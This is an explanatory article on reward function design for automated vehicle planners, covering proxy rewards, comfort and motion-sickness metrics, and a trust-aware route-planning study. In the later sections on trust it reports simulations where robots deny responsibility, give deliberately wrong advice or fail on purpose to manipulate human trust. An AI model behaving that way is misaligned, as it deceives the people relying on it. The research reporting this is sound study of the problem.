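# Reward design for user satisfaction and safety in automated vehicle planning

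## What a planner's reward function is

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus that does some or all of its own driving. The planner is the part of its software that chooses the route to the destination and the vehicle's movements over the next few seconds. Planners commonly give each option a score and choose the option with the highest score. The reward function is the formula that produces these scores.

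Designers want a high score to mean that passengers are satisfied with the drive and nobody gets hurt. A drive can often achieve both. But hard braking can prevent a collision while throwing passengers forward, so designers must decide how much discomfort a given reduction in risk is worth.

### Planning a route and planning a movement

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) splits planning into three jobs. Route planning finds a path through the road network and covers minutes or hours of driving. It doesn't need to account for nearby cars, and commercial products already do it well with standard search methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the path with the lowest total weight through a network where every link has a weight. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lane or giving way. Trajectory planning turns that manoeuvre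 into exact positions and times.

Motion planning consists of behaviour planning and trajectory planning, and it looks only seconds ahead. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) puts the decision horizon at about 5 seconds. On NAVSIM, a benchmark for research planners, *FactorDrive* (2026) plans a position every half second for the next 4 seconds.

Route planning and movement planning both need a score. A route's score can be as simple as its negative travel time, though a designer can add other things that passengers care about. A movement's score must combine the gap to a nearby cyclist, the speed limit and the jolt that passengers feel.

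### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment: the vehicle's own position and speed, the positions and speeds of the traffic around it, the route, the colour of the lights. An *action* is what the planner can do about it, which may be a decision to change lane, a whole trajectory or a direct command to the steering and the brakes. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the planner may face. (Many policies give probabilities over several actions, and the planner draws one.)

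After each action the reward function returns a number, the *reward* for that step. The sum of the rewards over one drive is the *return*. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a plain sum over the steps:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}, \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $G$ is the return and $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. The reward function $R$ computes $r_t$ from the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. A drive that passes through $T$ states has $T-1$ steps. Suppose a formula gives 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and subtracts 2 points for every second of hard braking. A car that covers 300 metres with 3 seconds of hard braking has a return of 30 − 6 = 24. A car that covers 280 metres in the same time with no hard braking has a return of 28, so its drive is better by this formula.

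Traffic varies from day to day, so the return from a single drive is a poor measure of a policy. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all the drives it might produce.

Many training methods also discount rewards, multiplying them by a smaller factor the further they are in the future. Discounting keeps endless sums finite, but it can also change which policy is best. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and its goal at 5. A move from position n costs n + 1, so the trip from 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, staying has an infinite total cost, so the robot should go to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, staying costs 10 in total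 and going costs about 11.4, so the best policy is to stay at 0.

That example counts costs where Knox and colleagues count rewards, and the two are the same thing with the sign reversed. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, put the relation in one line:

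$$r(s, a) = -c(s, a)$$

Costs can be turned into rewards by changing their sign. If three routes take 12, 15 and 20 minutes, their rewards are −12, −15 and −20, and the fastest route has the highest reward. Georgiev and colleagues prove that this change leaves the best policies the same whenever the total is a linear function of the costs of the single steps, which covers plain sums, discounted sums and averages. They still prefer to think in costs. They argue that thinking in rewards tempts designers to invent rewards that "motivate" a robot to act in some preconceived way, when the formula ought to measure something real such as time, energy or money.

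### Two uses for the same formula

During the drive, the planner can use a reward function to rank candidate trajectories. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a research planner, does this with a list of candidates fixed in advance:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the list, $o_t$ is what the sensors pick up at time $t$, and $s$ is the score. The planner computes $s$ for every trajectory on the list and drives the one with the highest score, $\tau^*$.

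*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a similar approach in Aurora's self-driving trucks. One part of the software proposes only behaviours that a truck could physically follow. Another part ranks the proposals using several requirements, including that the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another. The truck starts on the highest-scoring proposal, takes in new sensor data, and repeats the process many times a second. Bagnell describes reward as a measure of "goodness" and cost as a measure of "badness", but does not publish the terms or their weights.

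A planner can also search for a trajectory instead of choosing one from a fixed list. Hu and colleagues write trajectory planning as a search for the steering and acceleration commands that minimize a summed cost, while staying within the vehicle's physical limits and in obstacle-free space. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a scorer built to rank trajectories and uses it to search for new ones with even higher scores. *CLOVER* (2026) points out that a search for the highest estimated score may find a trajectory that the scorer has misjudged, because a trajectory's quality depends partly on where everyone else will be in three seconds, which the planner can only estimate.

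The other use of a reward function is in reinforcement learning, before the drive. The function grades what the policy does in training, and the training method adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In *FocusDrive* (2026), a typical recent example, the policy produces a group of driving plans for the same scene. The reward function grades each plan on collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, and training then makes the plans that scored better than the others in their group more likely. Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains a policy to copy recorded human driving and needs no reward function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), imitation learning is limited to reproducing behaviour it has seen, whereas a policy trained on long-term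 reward might find ways of driving better than people do.

Trial and error on public roads would cause real collisions, so most of this training happens in simulation. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react to the automated one. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, says it needs simulated traffic that reacts, and that such traffic makes reinforcement learning possible, among other techniques. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a separate system that judges the driving, called the Critic, alongside the Driver and the Simulator.

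One planner can combine both uses. Motional, another developer of automated vehicles, describes a planner that generates and ranks trajectories and also learns by reinforcement. The two uses differ in how engineers correct a wrong formula. In a ranker with an explicit formula, they can change a weight and alter the next decision. A trained policy generally needs more training, because its network learned from the old formula.

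### What goes into the formula, and whom it affects

Each measured quantity in a reward function is an *attribute*. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the driving attributes they found in published work into four groups:

- **Safety.** The simplest version is a fixed penalty for any collision. Others add a penalty when the time to collision falls below some threshold.
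- **Progress.** Designers usually reward the distance covered in each step, or the speed, or arrival at the destination.
- **Comfort.** The usual terms penalise strong acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.
- **Traffic rules.** Typical terms reward staying in lane and penalise speeding.

Most designers then add the terms together, often weighting each one. Comfort is the group most conspicuously left out. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose reward functions omit it.

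Knox and colleagues also name other things that matter about a drive: time spent, fuel, wear on the vehicle, pollution, and effects on people outside it. Their list of *stakeholders*, the people and bodies with an interest in how the vehicle drives, includes passengers, buyers, taxi and ride-hailing operators, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, and people who live along the road. A passenger late for a train and a resident of the street the car cuts through would write different reward functions.

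### The intended goal and the proxy reward

The *intended goal* is what the users, regulators or designers want from a drive, whether or not anyone has written it down as a formula. The *proxy reward* is the formula that the planner optimises as a stand-in for the intended goal.

Knox and colleagues observe that a car whose reward function counts only progress toward the destination may learn to accelerate and brake harshly, because the function does not penalize harsh driving. The fault lies in the reward function rather than the learning. The function is a proxy for the intended goal, and it leaves out the part of that goal that concerns passengers' comfort.

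*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses a reward with four terms. One rewards distance along the lane, one rewards speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, one penalizes straying from the middle of the lane, and the last gives a bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. None of them measures acceleration or jerk. Over a completed route, the speed term adds up to the same total at any pace, because speed summed over equal time steps is proportional to distance. With discounting, however, earlier rewards would count for more, so the car would gain by reaching 80 km/h as fast as it could. That may be harmless in a research task with nobody on board, but with passengers it would be a small case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal.

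### Why driving rewards are hard to write

Adding a comfort term would fix one flaw in that formula, but Li and colleagues still call reward design an open problem. Knox and colleagues, who reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, give four reasons why it is hard to get right.

The designer of a reward function must combine many attributes of driving into a single number, and each attribute needs a definition before it can be weighed against the rest. Even progress is hard to define. An obvious measure is the share of the route completed, but it gives the same 50% average to a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. The authors would much rather use the one that cancels. Traffic law is even harder to quantify, because the penalties for breaking it include fines,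 hours lost in court and sometimes time in prison, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

Having many stakeholders makes reward design harder, because their interests differ and the right balance among them changes with the vehicle and the place. Driving customs vary by region, and the best reward function might too. Knox and colleagues suggest either writing many reward functions or giving one function the context as an input. Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found that none of the papers they reviewed had adapted its reward to context.

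There is no accepted way to tell whether one reward function is better than another, and Knox and colleagues found no research that measures how well a reward function matches what its stakeholders want. In practice, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and adjust the formula until they like the result. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This approach risks fitting the formula to one training method and one set of test roads. The same researchers offer eight quick checks for common faults, but a formula that passes them all may still be bad. Some of this work may be automated. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), AI models wrote and compared reward functions for a racing game from plain-text instructions, and the resulting drivers were competitive with a champion-level system.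 The method still used human feedback, and winning a race is a much clearer goal than driving a passenger to work.

Finally, much of what makes a drive good or bad, above all whether it reached the destination, is known only at the end. A planner that acts ten times a second takes 12,000 actions in a 20-minute drive, and a single reward at the end provides little information about which of them mattered. Designers are therefore tempted to add small rewards along the way, called *shaping rewards*, for habits that look like good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. These can speed up learning, but a car that earns points for keeping to the middle of its lane also loses points when it moves over to give a cyclist room.

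## A worked case: route planning rewarded for trust and safety

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a route planner small enough to check by hand. The planner is for a car that drives itself while a person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Its reward function is designed to promote "better user satisfaction and safety".

Ordinary route planners minimise distance, time or energy, and ignore whether the driver trusts the car. But a driver who doubts the car can cope with pedestrians may prefer a longer freeway route to a shorter one through town. Sheng and colleagues treat trust as the driver's willingness to hand responsibility to the car and accept some risk of harm, based on their own judgement of what the car can do.

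### Planning around a hidden state

The example uses a map with 11 locations, labelled A to K, and a car that must get from A to K. Each stretch of road has at most one incident: a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane, or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The car has information about any incident on the next stretch. When it reaches an incident, the driver either leaves the car in control or takes over.

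The planner can observe the car's position and the incident, but not the driver's trust. The model is therefore a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is a model for making decisions when part of the state is hidden. The planner works with probabilities for the hidden part and picks the actions with the highest expected return. The state has four parts: the position, the type of incident, whether the car can handle it, and the driver's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust changes after each incident:

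$$u_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha u_t + \beta,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $u_t$ is trust before the incident and $u_{t+1}$ is trust after it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\alpha u_t + \beta$. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the type of incident, whether the driver took over, and whether the car handled the incident successfully.

### The reward table

Each stretch of road adds one of these numbers to the return:

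| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving succeeds | +3 | +2 | +1 | +5 |
| Automated driving fails | −9 | −6 | 0 | n/a |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Sheng and colleagues ranked the successes by how hard the driving is and the failures by how much damage they could do. Manual driving earns nothing because they wanted drivers to be free to read or use their phones. An empty road earns the most because no failure or takeover can happen there.

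These numbers imply a level of acceptable risk. Suppose the car handles a pedestrian safely with probability $p$. Leaving it in charge then earns $3p - 9(1-p)$ on average, while taking over earns 0. The two are equal when

$$3p - 9(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.75$$

The break-even probability for the obstacle is also 0.75, since $2p - 6(1-p)$ is zero there. This is the table's *indifference point*, the level of risk at which a risky drive and a safe alternative have the same expected reward. A car that failed with one pedestrian in five would still average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 points, so by this table the driver should not take over. The table also gives manual driving a flat 0, which ignores the risk that a human driver hits someone.

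With the truck, automated driving can't score worse than manual driving at any level of reliability, because the penalty for failure is zero. That zero is hard to defend, since failing here would presumably mean drifting out of the lane toward an oncoming truck, which could be the deadliest crash of the three. The zero may have been carried over from an earlier project that Sheng and colleagues say inspired theirs. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear a table while a person watched and could step in. Their rewards for success and failure were 3 and −9 for a wine glass, 2 and −4 for a can of fish, and 1 and 0 for a plastic water bottle. Zero was reasonable for the bottle because dropping a sealed water bottle does no harm.

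Giving more points for harder driving is a reasonable way to grade a driver, but it also lets a route planner raise its score by choosing harder roads. If nobody takes over and the car always copes, a street with a pedestrian earns 3 points and a street with an oncoming truck earns 1, so the planner chooses the street with the pedestrian. It would make the same choice even if it expected the car to fail there one time in ten, because the expected return would be 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The table also has no penalty for distance, so on a larger map a detour past a few more pedestrians could raise the return. This didn't arise in the experiments, where every route had four stretches.

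### Predicting when drivers take over

The planner controls only the route, so it needs a prediction of what the driver will do at each incident. The prediction has two steps:

$$b = S(\kappa u + \lambda), \qquad q = S\big(b\,r^{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r^{\text{failure}}\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The driver's trust $u$ determines $b$, the driver's belief that the car will cope, and $b$ determines $q$, the probability that the driver leaves the car in charge. The function $S$ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ come from data and differ by incident. For comparison, the team built a trust-free model, in which $b$ is a fixed number for each type of incident.

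The two $r$ terms come from the reward table, so drivers in the model value a struck pedestrian and an undisturbed ride exactly as the designers do. With a pedestrian ahead, a driver who is 90% sure of the car leaves it in charge with probability $S(1.8)$, or 86%. For a driver who is 60% sure, the probability is $S(-1.8)$, or 14%.

Chen and colleagues had used the same formula, but they told participants the rewards before the task began. Sheng and colleagues describe no such briefing, so nothing links their drivers' values to those in the table. The same rewards are also used both to guide the planner and to predict when drivers take over. If designers raised the penalty for hitting a pedestrian from 9 to 90 to make the planner more careful, the model would also predict that the driver who is 90% sure almost always takes over. The real driver would not have changed, so the team would have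 to fit $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ again.

To fit the models, the team recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched a driver's-eye video of a car approaching an incident, said whether they would take over, and saw the car or the driver deal with it. They then rated the car on four questions about its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Each person did this nine times, three for each type of incident.

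The trust-based model fitted the takeover choices better, with a log-likelihood of −359.37 against −446.83 for the trust-free model. Log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, and closer to zero is better. The trust-based model has a few more adjustable numbers, which always helps a fit, but that doesn't explain a gap of about 87 points. This is much stronger evidence than Chen and colleagues had for the wine glass and the bottles, where the log-likelihoods were −153.37 and −156.40 and the difference could have been chance.

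The videos contained no crashes or near misses because of the ethics board's restrictions. The data therefore don't show how trust changes after the car fails, though the model can represent this. Ratings tended to rise when people left the car in charge and to stay level or fall when they took over.

### Two routes with the same incidents

The team assumed that the car always handles incidents safely, though drivers don't know this. They then computed the best route under each model of the driver:

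| | Trust-based route | Trust-free route |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited | A-D-G-J-K | A-C-E-H-K |
| First stretch | Truck, +1 | Pedestrian, +3 |
| Second stretch | Empty, +5 | Empty, +5 |
| Third stretch | Obstacle, +2 | Obstacle, +2 |
| Fourth stretch | Pedestrian, +3 | Truck, +1 |
| Return with no takeovers | 11 | 11 |

Both routes have the same incidents in a different order, and both earn 11 if the driver never takes over, so the trust-based route can earn more only by reducing takeovers. It starts with the easy truck and an empty road so that the driver's trust can grow before the pedestrian, where a takeover carries a 3-point penalty. In the 60% and 90% example above, the added trust would raise the expected reward at the pedestrian from about 0.4 to 2.6. The robot arm in the earlier project similarly cleared the water bottles first and left the wine glass for last.

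The experiment may overstate what a planner gains by modelling trust. In the trust-free model, the chance of a takeover depends only on the type of incident, so the order of incidents doesn't matter and the two routes have the same expected return. A planner that ignored trust could just as well have chosen A-D-G-J-K, but the baseline happened to choose the route that meets the pedestrian first, which is the hardest start for a nervous driver.

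Because failure was ruled out, the −9 and the −6 never directly affected any route's score. They mattered only in the takeover formula, where they made the simulated driver more likely to take over. The planner was in effect maximising a weighted count of incidents in which the driver did not take over.

### The simulator study

Twenty-two people from the university community, with an average age of 23.7, then drove in a simulator on a tilting platform, eleven on each route. An alarm and a message announced every incident, and participants used buttons on the steering wheel to take over and to record their trust.

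People on the trust-based route earned higher returns, as the team had hypothesised (F(1,20) = 9.14, significant at the 1% level). But the researchers calculated those returns from each person's takeovers, using the same reward table that the planner had optimised for. The result was not guaranteed, since people might have taken over just as often on both routes, and it supports the prediction that an easier start leads to fewer takeovers. It can't show that the drive was more satisfying or safer, because the table assumes that a takeover is a loss. Someone who took the wheel at the crossing and felt better for it would have lowered the score.

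The takeover formula was less accurate for the truck. Because the truck's rewards are 1 and 0, the predicted chance of a takeover there is never below about 27%, even for a driver who is certain that the car will cope. That would mean around six takeovers among 22 people, but there were none.

Better evidence comes from the survey after the drive, because its answers don't depend on the reward table. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 7. Those who had taken the trust-based route:

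- believed more strongly that the car could get them to their destination safely
- found the route easier to drive and found it easier to take over
- had less concern about using the car on that route
- thought the route fitted better with how they would like to drive
- considered the car more reliable

Participants were roughly neutral on whether the route was dangerous. Trust recorded during the drive was also generally higher on the trust-based route, though it fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. The people who gave more favorable survey answers had therefore just gone through the worst part of their route, which makes the survey a little more convincing. Still, Sheng and colleagues report no significance tests for the survey, which compares 11 people on one route with 11 on another.

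They acknowledge several limits. They studied only three kinds of incident on one small map. Their software could handle far bigger problems, but each new map or incident would need new experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. The trust model averages over 100 people, and a real car would need to track its own driver, with sensors in the cabin and some way to protect the data.

### Trading trust against distance and energy

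The reward table leaves out much of what people want from a route, so the team also looked at trade-offs. They plotted two measures of trust, the average along the route and the level on arrival, each against distance, total energy, energy per mile and "user satisfaction". Each plot shows the *Pareto curve*, the set of options where neither objective can improve without worsening the other. To find it, they gave the two objectives weights adding up to 1, changed the weights in steps of 0.01, and computed the best policy each time.

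With all the weight on distance, the planner takes the shortest route, A-C-E-I-K. With all the weight on trust at the destination, it takes the longer A-D-F-H-K. Equal weights give a compromise, A-B-E-I-K. The energy curves depend partly on an assumption that manual driving uses 1.25 times as much energy per mile, so a takeover costs energy as well as points. A supporting page, PRISM's *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, offers the models and reward definitions for download. (PRISM is the program that the team used for this analysis.)

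The "user satisfaction" objective is the entire reward table, including the penalties for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle, and it was built without asking users what they found satisfying. Because the objective includes safety, none of the curves shows how much safety a driver would give up for a more pleasant trip, the trade-off a regulator would most want to see. The analysis does show that trust and this version of satisfaction are different, since no policy maximised both at once.

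### When the car can fail

Sheng and colleagues say in their introduction that overtrust, meaning more trust than the car's abilities justify, can be catastrophic, and they cite fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Overtrust is dangerous because real cars fail. If a car never failed, takeovers would always be unnecessary and more trust couldn't hurt anyone.

Suppose the car handled only 60% of pedestrians safely, but the planner assumed 100%. The planner would still use the strategy that worked in the simulator, putting the easy stretches first so that the driver is confident in the car by the time it reaches the pedestrian. The driver would then be least likely to take over where it mattered most. If the driver's belief in the car rises from 60% to 90% on the way, the chance of leaving the car in charge rises from 14% to 86%. Even if every takeover is safe, the chance of an unsafe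 encounter with the pedestrian rises from about 6% to 34%.

A planner that accounted for its own failure rate would do better. At a 60% failure rate, leaving the car in control at the pedestrian averages −1.8 points, compared with 0 for a takeover, so the same reward table would favour a driver who trusts the car less. Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of case with their robot arm. They gave it a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. They also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, which reduced the reward lost by failing deliberately.

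Under the best policy, the robot started with the can of fish to test whether the person would step in. If the person did nothing, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the water bottles to make the person wary before it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference was modest but statistically significant. A car can't safely teach caution by failing at small things, but it could warn the driver or choose another street.

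Trust is also a poor objective because a machine can raise it without getting better at its job. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studied people who could either send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or control it manually. It found that after a failed delivery, people were more likely to keep a high level of trust if the robot denied responsibility than if it responded in other ways, such as apologising and promising to do better. A system that can talk and is rewarded only for trust could therefore learn to deny responsibility for its failures.

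Leaving trust out of the reward doesn't solve the problem if the planner still models trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear. Its reward counted only the person's health and the time spent. When the simulated person tended to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advised, the best policy was sometimes to give the wrong advice on purpose. Similarly, *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) concludes that an intelligent robot planning around a trusting person exploits that trust.

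Guo and colleagues proposed giving the robot a small bonus for actions that raise trust, with the bonus shrinking as the mission goes on. In their simulations, this encouraged the robot to build trust without a large loss in performance. But the bonus corrects for too little trust, whereas a driver who reads at the wheel of an unreliable car trusts it too much.

### Asking for the right amount of trust

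In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers made trust a requirement for the planner. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the car had to visit three places in order, keep trust at 2 or above on the 7-point scale, and arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust was 6 or higher. The planner maximised the chance of meeting all these conditions.

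Twenty-one people tried the planner in a simulator, each taking both trust-aware routes and shortest-distance routes. The drives met the requirements 85% of the time on the trust-aware routes and 77.5% on the shortest routes, a gap of about three drives in 42. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest routes. Both differences are small, and the takeover model came from the same 100 people who had never seen a crash.

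Watching the car succeed repeatedly did not always raise trust. Participants told Yu and colleagues that they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. A route planner can't change when the car brakes, because the part of the software that plans movements controls braking.

The requirement also set a minimum for trust but no maximum, so a driver who trusted the car completely would always satisfy it. The method could express a maximum just as easily, but choosing one would be hard because the right value depends on how reliably the car handles each kind of incident, and a single trust score covers them all.

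Lu Feng, who worked on both of these driving studies, now argues that the objective should be appropriate reliance. Feng's review of how drivers interact with automated cars, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), treats trust as useful only as far as it helps to explain and support such reliance. A person can be happy to hand over control but unfit to take it back. Satisfaction doesn't show that reliance is justified either. Feng cites a study of passengers negotiating with an automated vehicle, in which favourable ratings accompanied attempts to get around its refusal to speed.

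The review also warns against applying the trust model from one route-planning study to other functions of the car. A driver may value the car's directions but not want it to handle a difficult merge. To find out whether reliance is justified, Feng recommends observing people after they have seen the car succeed and fail: what they delegate to it, how closely they monitor it, and how they respond when it reaches its limits.

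## What user satisfaction means and how it is measured

"User satisfaction", the term Sheng and colleagues used for their reward table, covers at least five things, and a ride can do well on one and badly on another.

| What the passenger may be satisfied with | Common ways to put a number on it |
|---|---|
| Physical comfort | Limits on acceleration and jerk, discomfort ratings |
| Freedom from motion sickness | Frequency-weighted acceleration, nausea ratings |
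| Feeling safe | Questionnaires, hand-held dials, skin conductance, takeovers |
| The driving style | Ratings, rankings, the settings people choose |
| The trip as a whole, including its length | Travel time, star ratings, repeat use |

Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, criticize studies for using terms such as "comfort" and "perceived safety" interchangeably and often leaving them undefined. A planner tuned to what one study calls "comfort" may therefore be tuned to what another calls "perceived safety".

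### Physical comfort

Most planners treat physical comfort as low acceleration and low jerk. At an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared (m/s²), a car's speed changes by 3.6 km/h every second. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in m/s³. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which passengers were comfortable with peak braking of 0.5 to 1.3 m/s².

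Official limits can be much looser. ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), who measured discomfort directly in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, say the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values.

Researchers put 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pulses of motion, forward, backward and sideways, and gave each one a number for discomfort. Afterwards they wrote down which numbers on their own scale meant "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, so the researchers could compare ratings between people.

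Two of these pulses show why a jerk limit is not enough. The acceleration in a sine-shaped pulse rises to a peak $A$, swings to the same value in the other direction and returns to zero. If the peak jerk is $J$, the pulse lasts

$$T = \frac{2\pi A}{J}$$

Two rides can meet the same jerk limit but differ in comfort. Suppose each ride contains one forward acceleration pulse with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³, so both pass a limit of 8 m/s³. In the first ride, the acceleration peaks at 0.75 m/s² and the pulse lasts 0.6 seconds. In the second, it peaks at 1.7 m/s² and lasts 1.3 seconds. By the thresholds de Winkel and colleagues estimated, the first pulse feels "good" (up to 0.89 m/s²) and the second feels "bad" (1.23 to 1.89 m/s²). Sideways motion is harder to tolerate, so every threshold is 0.25 m/s² lower.

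Their fitted formula for forward sine-shaped pulses gives nearly the same answer, on a scale from 1 for "excellent" to 7 for "terrible":

$$\text{discomfort} = \beta_0 + 2.297A - 0.052J$$

The constant $\beta_0$ cancels when comparing two pulses, and the difference in acceleration makes the second ride about 2.2 steps worse.

The minus sign in front of the jerk term is surprising, because it means that higher jerk made a pulse slightly more comfortable. This is probably because, for a given peak acceleration, higher jerk makes the pulse shorter. Some participants said that the briefest pulses hardly bothered them, though others disliked the stronger kick. Jerk lowered discomfort for 12 people and raised it for 6. De Winkel and colleagues did not test the abrupt onset of emergency braking, and they don't rule out that high jerk makes discomfort worse. Horn and colleagues also cite earlier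 work in which jerk mattered more than acceleration. The result therefore supports using an acceleration term alongside the jerk penalty rather than in place of it.

### Motion sickness

Motion sickness comes mainly from slow swaying, at frequencies below about 0.5 hertz (one cycle every two seconds). A jerk limit does almost nothing to prevent it, because slow swaying produces little jerk. Swaying once every five seconds is close to the worst frequency for nausea, but at a peak acceleration of 1 m/s² its peak jerk is only 1.3 m/s³. Passengers who read or watch a screen are at particular risk because they can't see the next bend coming.

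Researchers can measure motion sickness by asking people how ill they feel. In *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (2026), passengers watched videos in the curtained-off back seats of electric cars and rated their sickness every two minutes during a 30-minute drive. But a planner needs a measure that it can compute from the motion before passengers feel ill.

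The usual measure of motion sickness is frequency-weighted acceleration. A filter keeps the frequencies that make people sick and weakens the rest, and the filtered acceleration is squared and added up over the ride. The choice of filter matters because the standard method in ISO 2631-1 mainly covers vertical motion, while *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites evidence that horizontal motion is the main cause of sickness in cars. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (2025) found that accelerations in ordinary driving fall in a narrow band of low frequencies, which makes simple filters more plausible for planning.

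Rajesh, Zheng and Shyrokau (2023), in *Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a measure into a reward function:

$$D = \int_0^T \left(\tilde a_x^2 + \tilde a_y^2\right)dt, \qquad R = -(WT + D)$$

Here $\tilde a_x$ and $\tilde a_y$ are the filtered accelerations along and across the car, $T$ is the travel time, and $W$ is the amount of discomfort that counts the same as one second of travel time. Without the time term, the planner would learn to drive very slowly.

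The team trained one planner with the filters and one without, then ran both on 10,000 simulated drives along a 100-metre road with one bend. Average frequency-weighted discomfort was 19.61 without the filters and 17.73 with them, a 9.6% reduction. Travel time hardly changed, at 9.78 and 9.87 seconds.

These drives had no passengers, so the 9.6% is a reduction in the formula's output. It is unknown whether passengers would feel 9.6% less nausea or notice any difference. The drives also lasted only ten seconds, far less than the half-hour that researchers use to study sickness in people.

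In one example, the planner with the filters cornered more gently but changed speed more sharply before and after the bend. Its speed ranged from 6.4 to 11.5 m/s, while the other planner's stayed between 7.0 and 9.7 m/s. Its filter gave less weight to acceleration along the road, so the planner used more of it. A passenger might feel less sick but more thrown about, and might not like that trade-off.

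Rajesh and colleagues had six volunteers drive a real car through two roundabouts. At one roundabout, the planner's discomfort score was close to that of the better drivers. At the other, three of the human drives scored better than even a slower planner that searched directly for the best score. The team attributes the planners' worse scores there partly to the simple curves that both had to use for their paths.

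### Feeling safe

Late braking can frighten a passenger even if the driver noticed the hazard all along and the car stops in plenty of time. Knox and colleagues describe the moment before such braking, when the passenger can't tell whether the driver has noticed the hazard.

A car's movements alone can't explain why passengers feel unsafe in automated driving, as van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. They had 32 people ride in a moving simulator and rate their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). The car approached a stop sign in either a calm or a dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Apart from a longer wait at the sign, the car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian.

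The pedestrian made no difference to comfort in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. A reward term based only on acceleration and jerk would give the dynamic drives with and without the pedestrian the same score.

The opposite mistake is to give a high score to a smooth ride in which the car follows too closely. A car 15 metres behind a lorry, with both moving at a steady 108 km/h, has zero acceleration and jerk. The time to collision, which assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed, is infinite because the gap isn't closing. But the car is only half a second behind the lorry, and a passenger looking ahead may be alarmed. A passenger reading a book may be happy despite being in the same danger.

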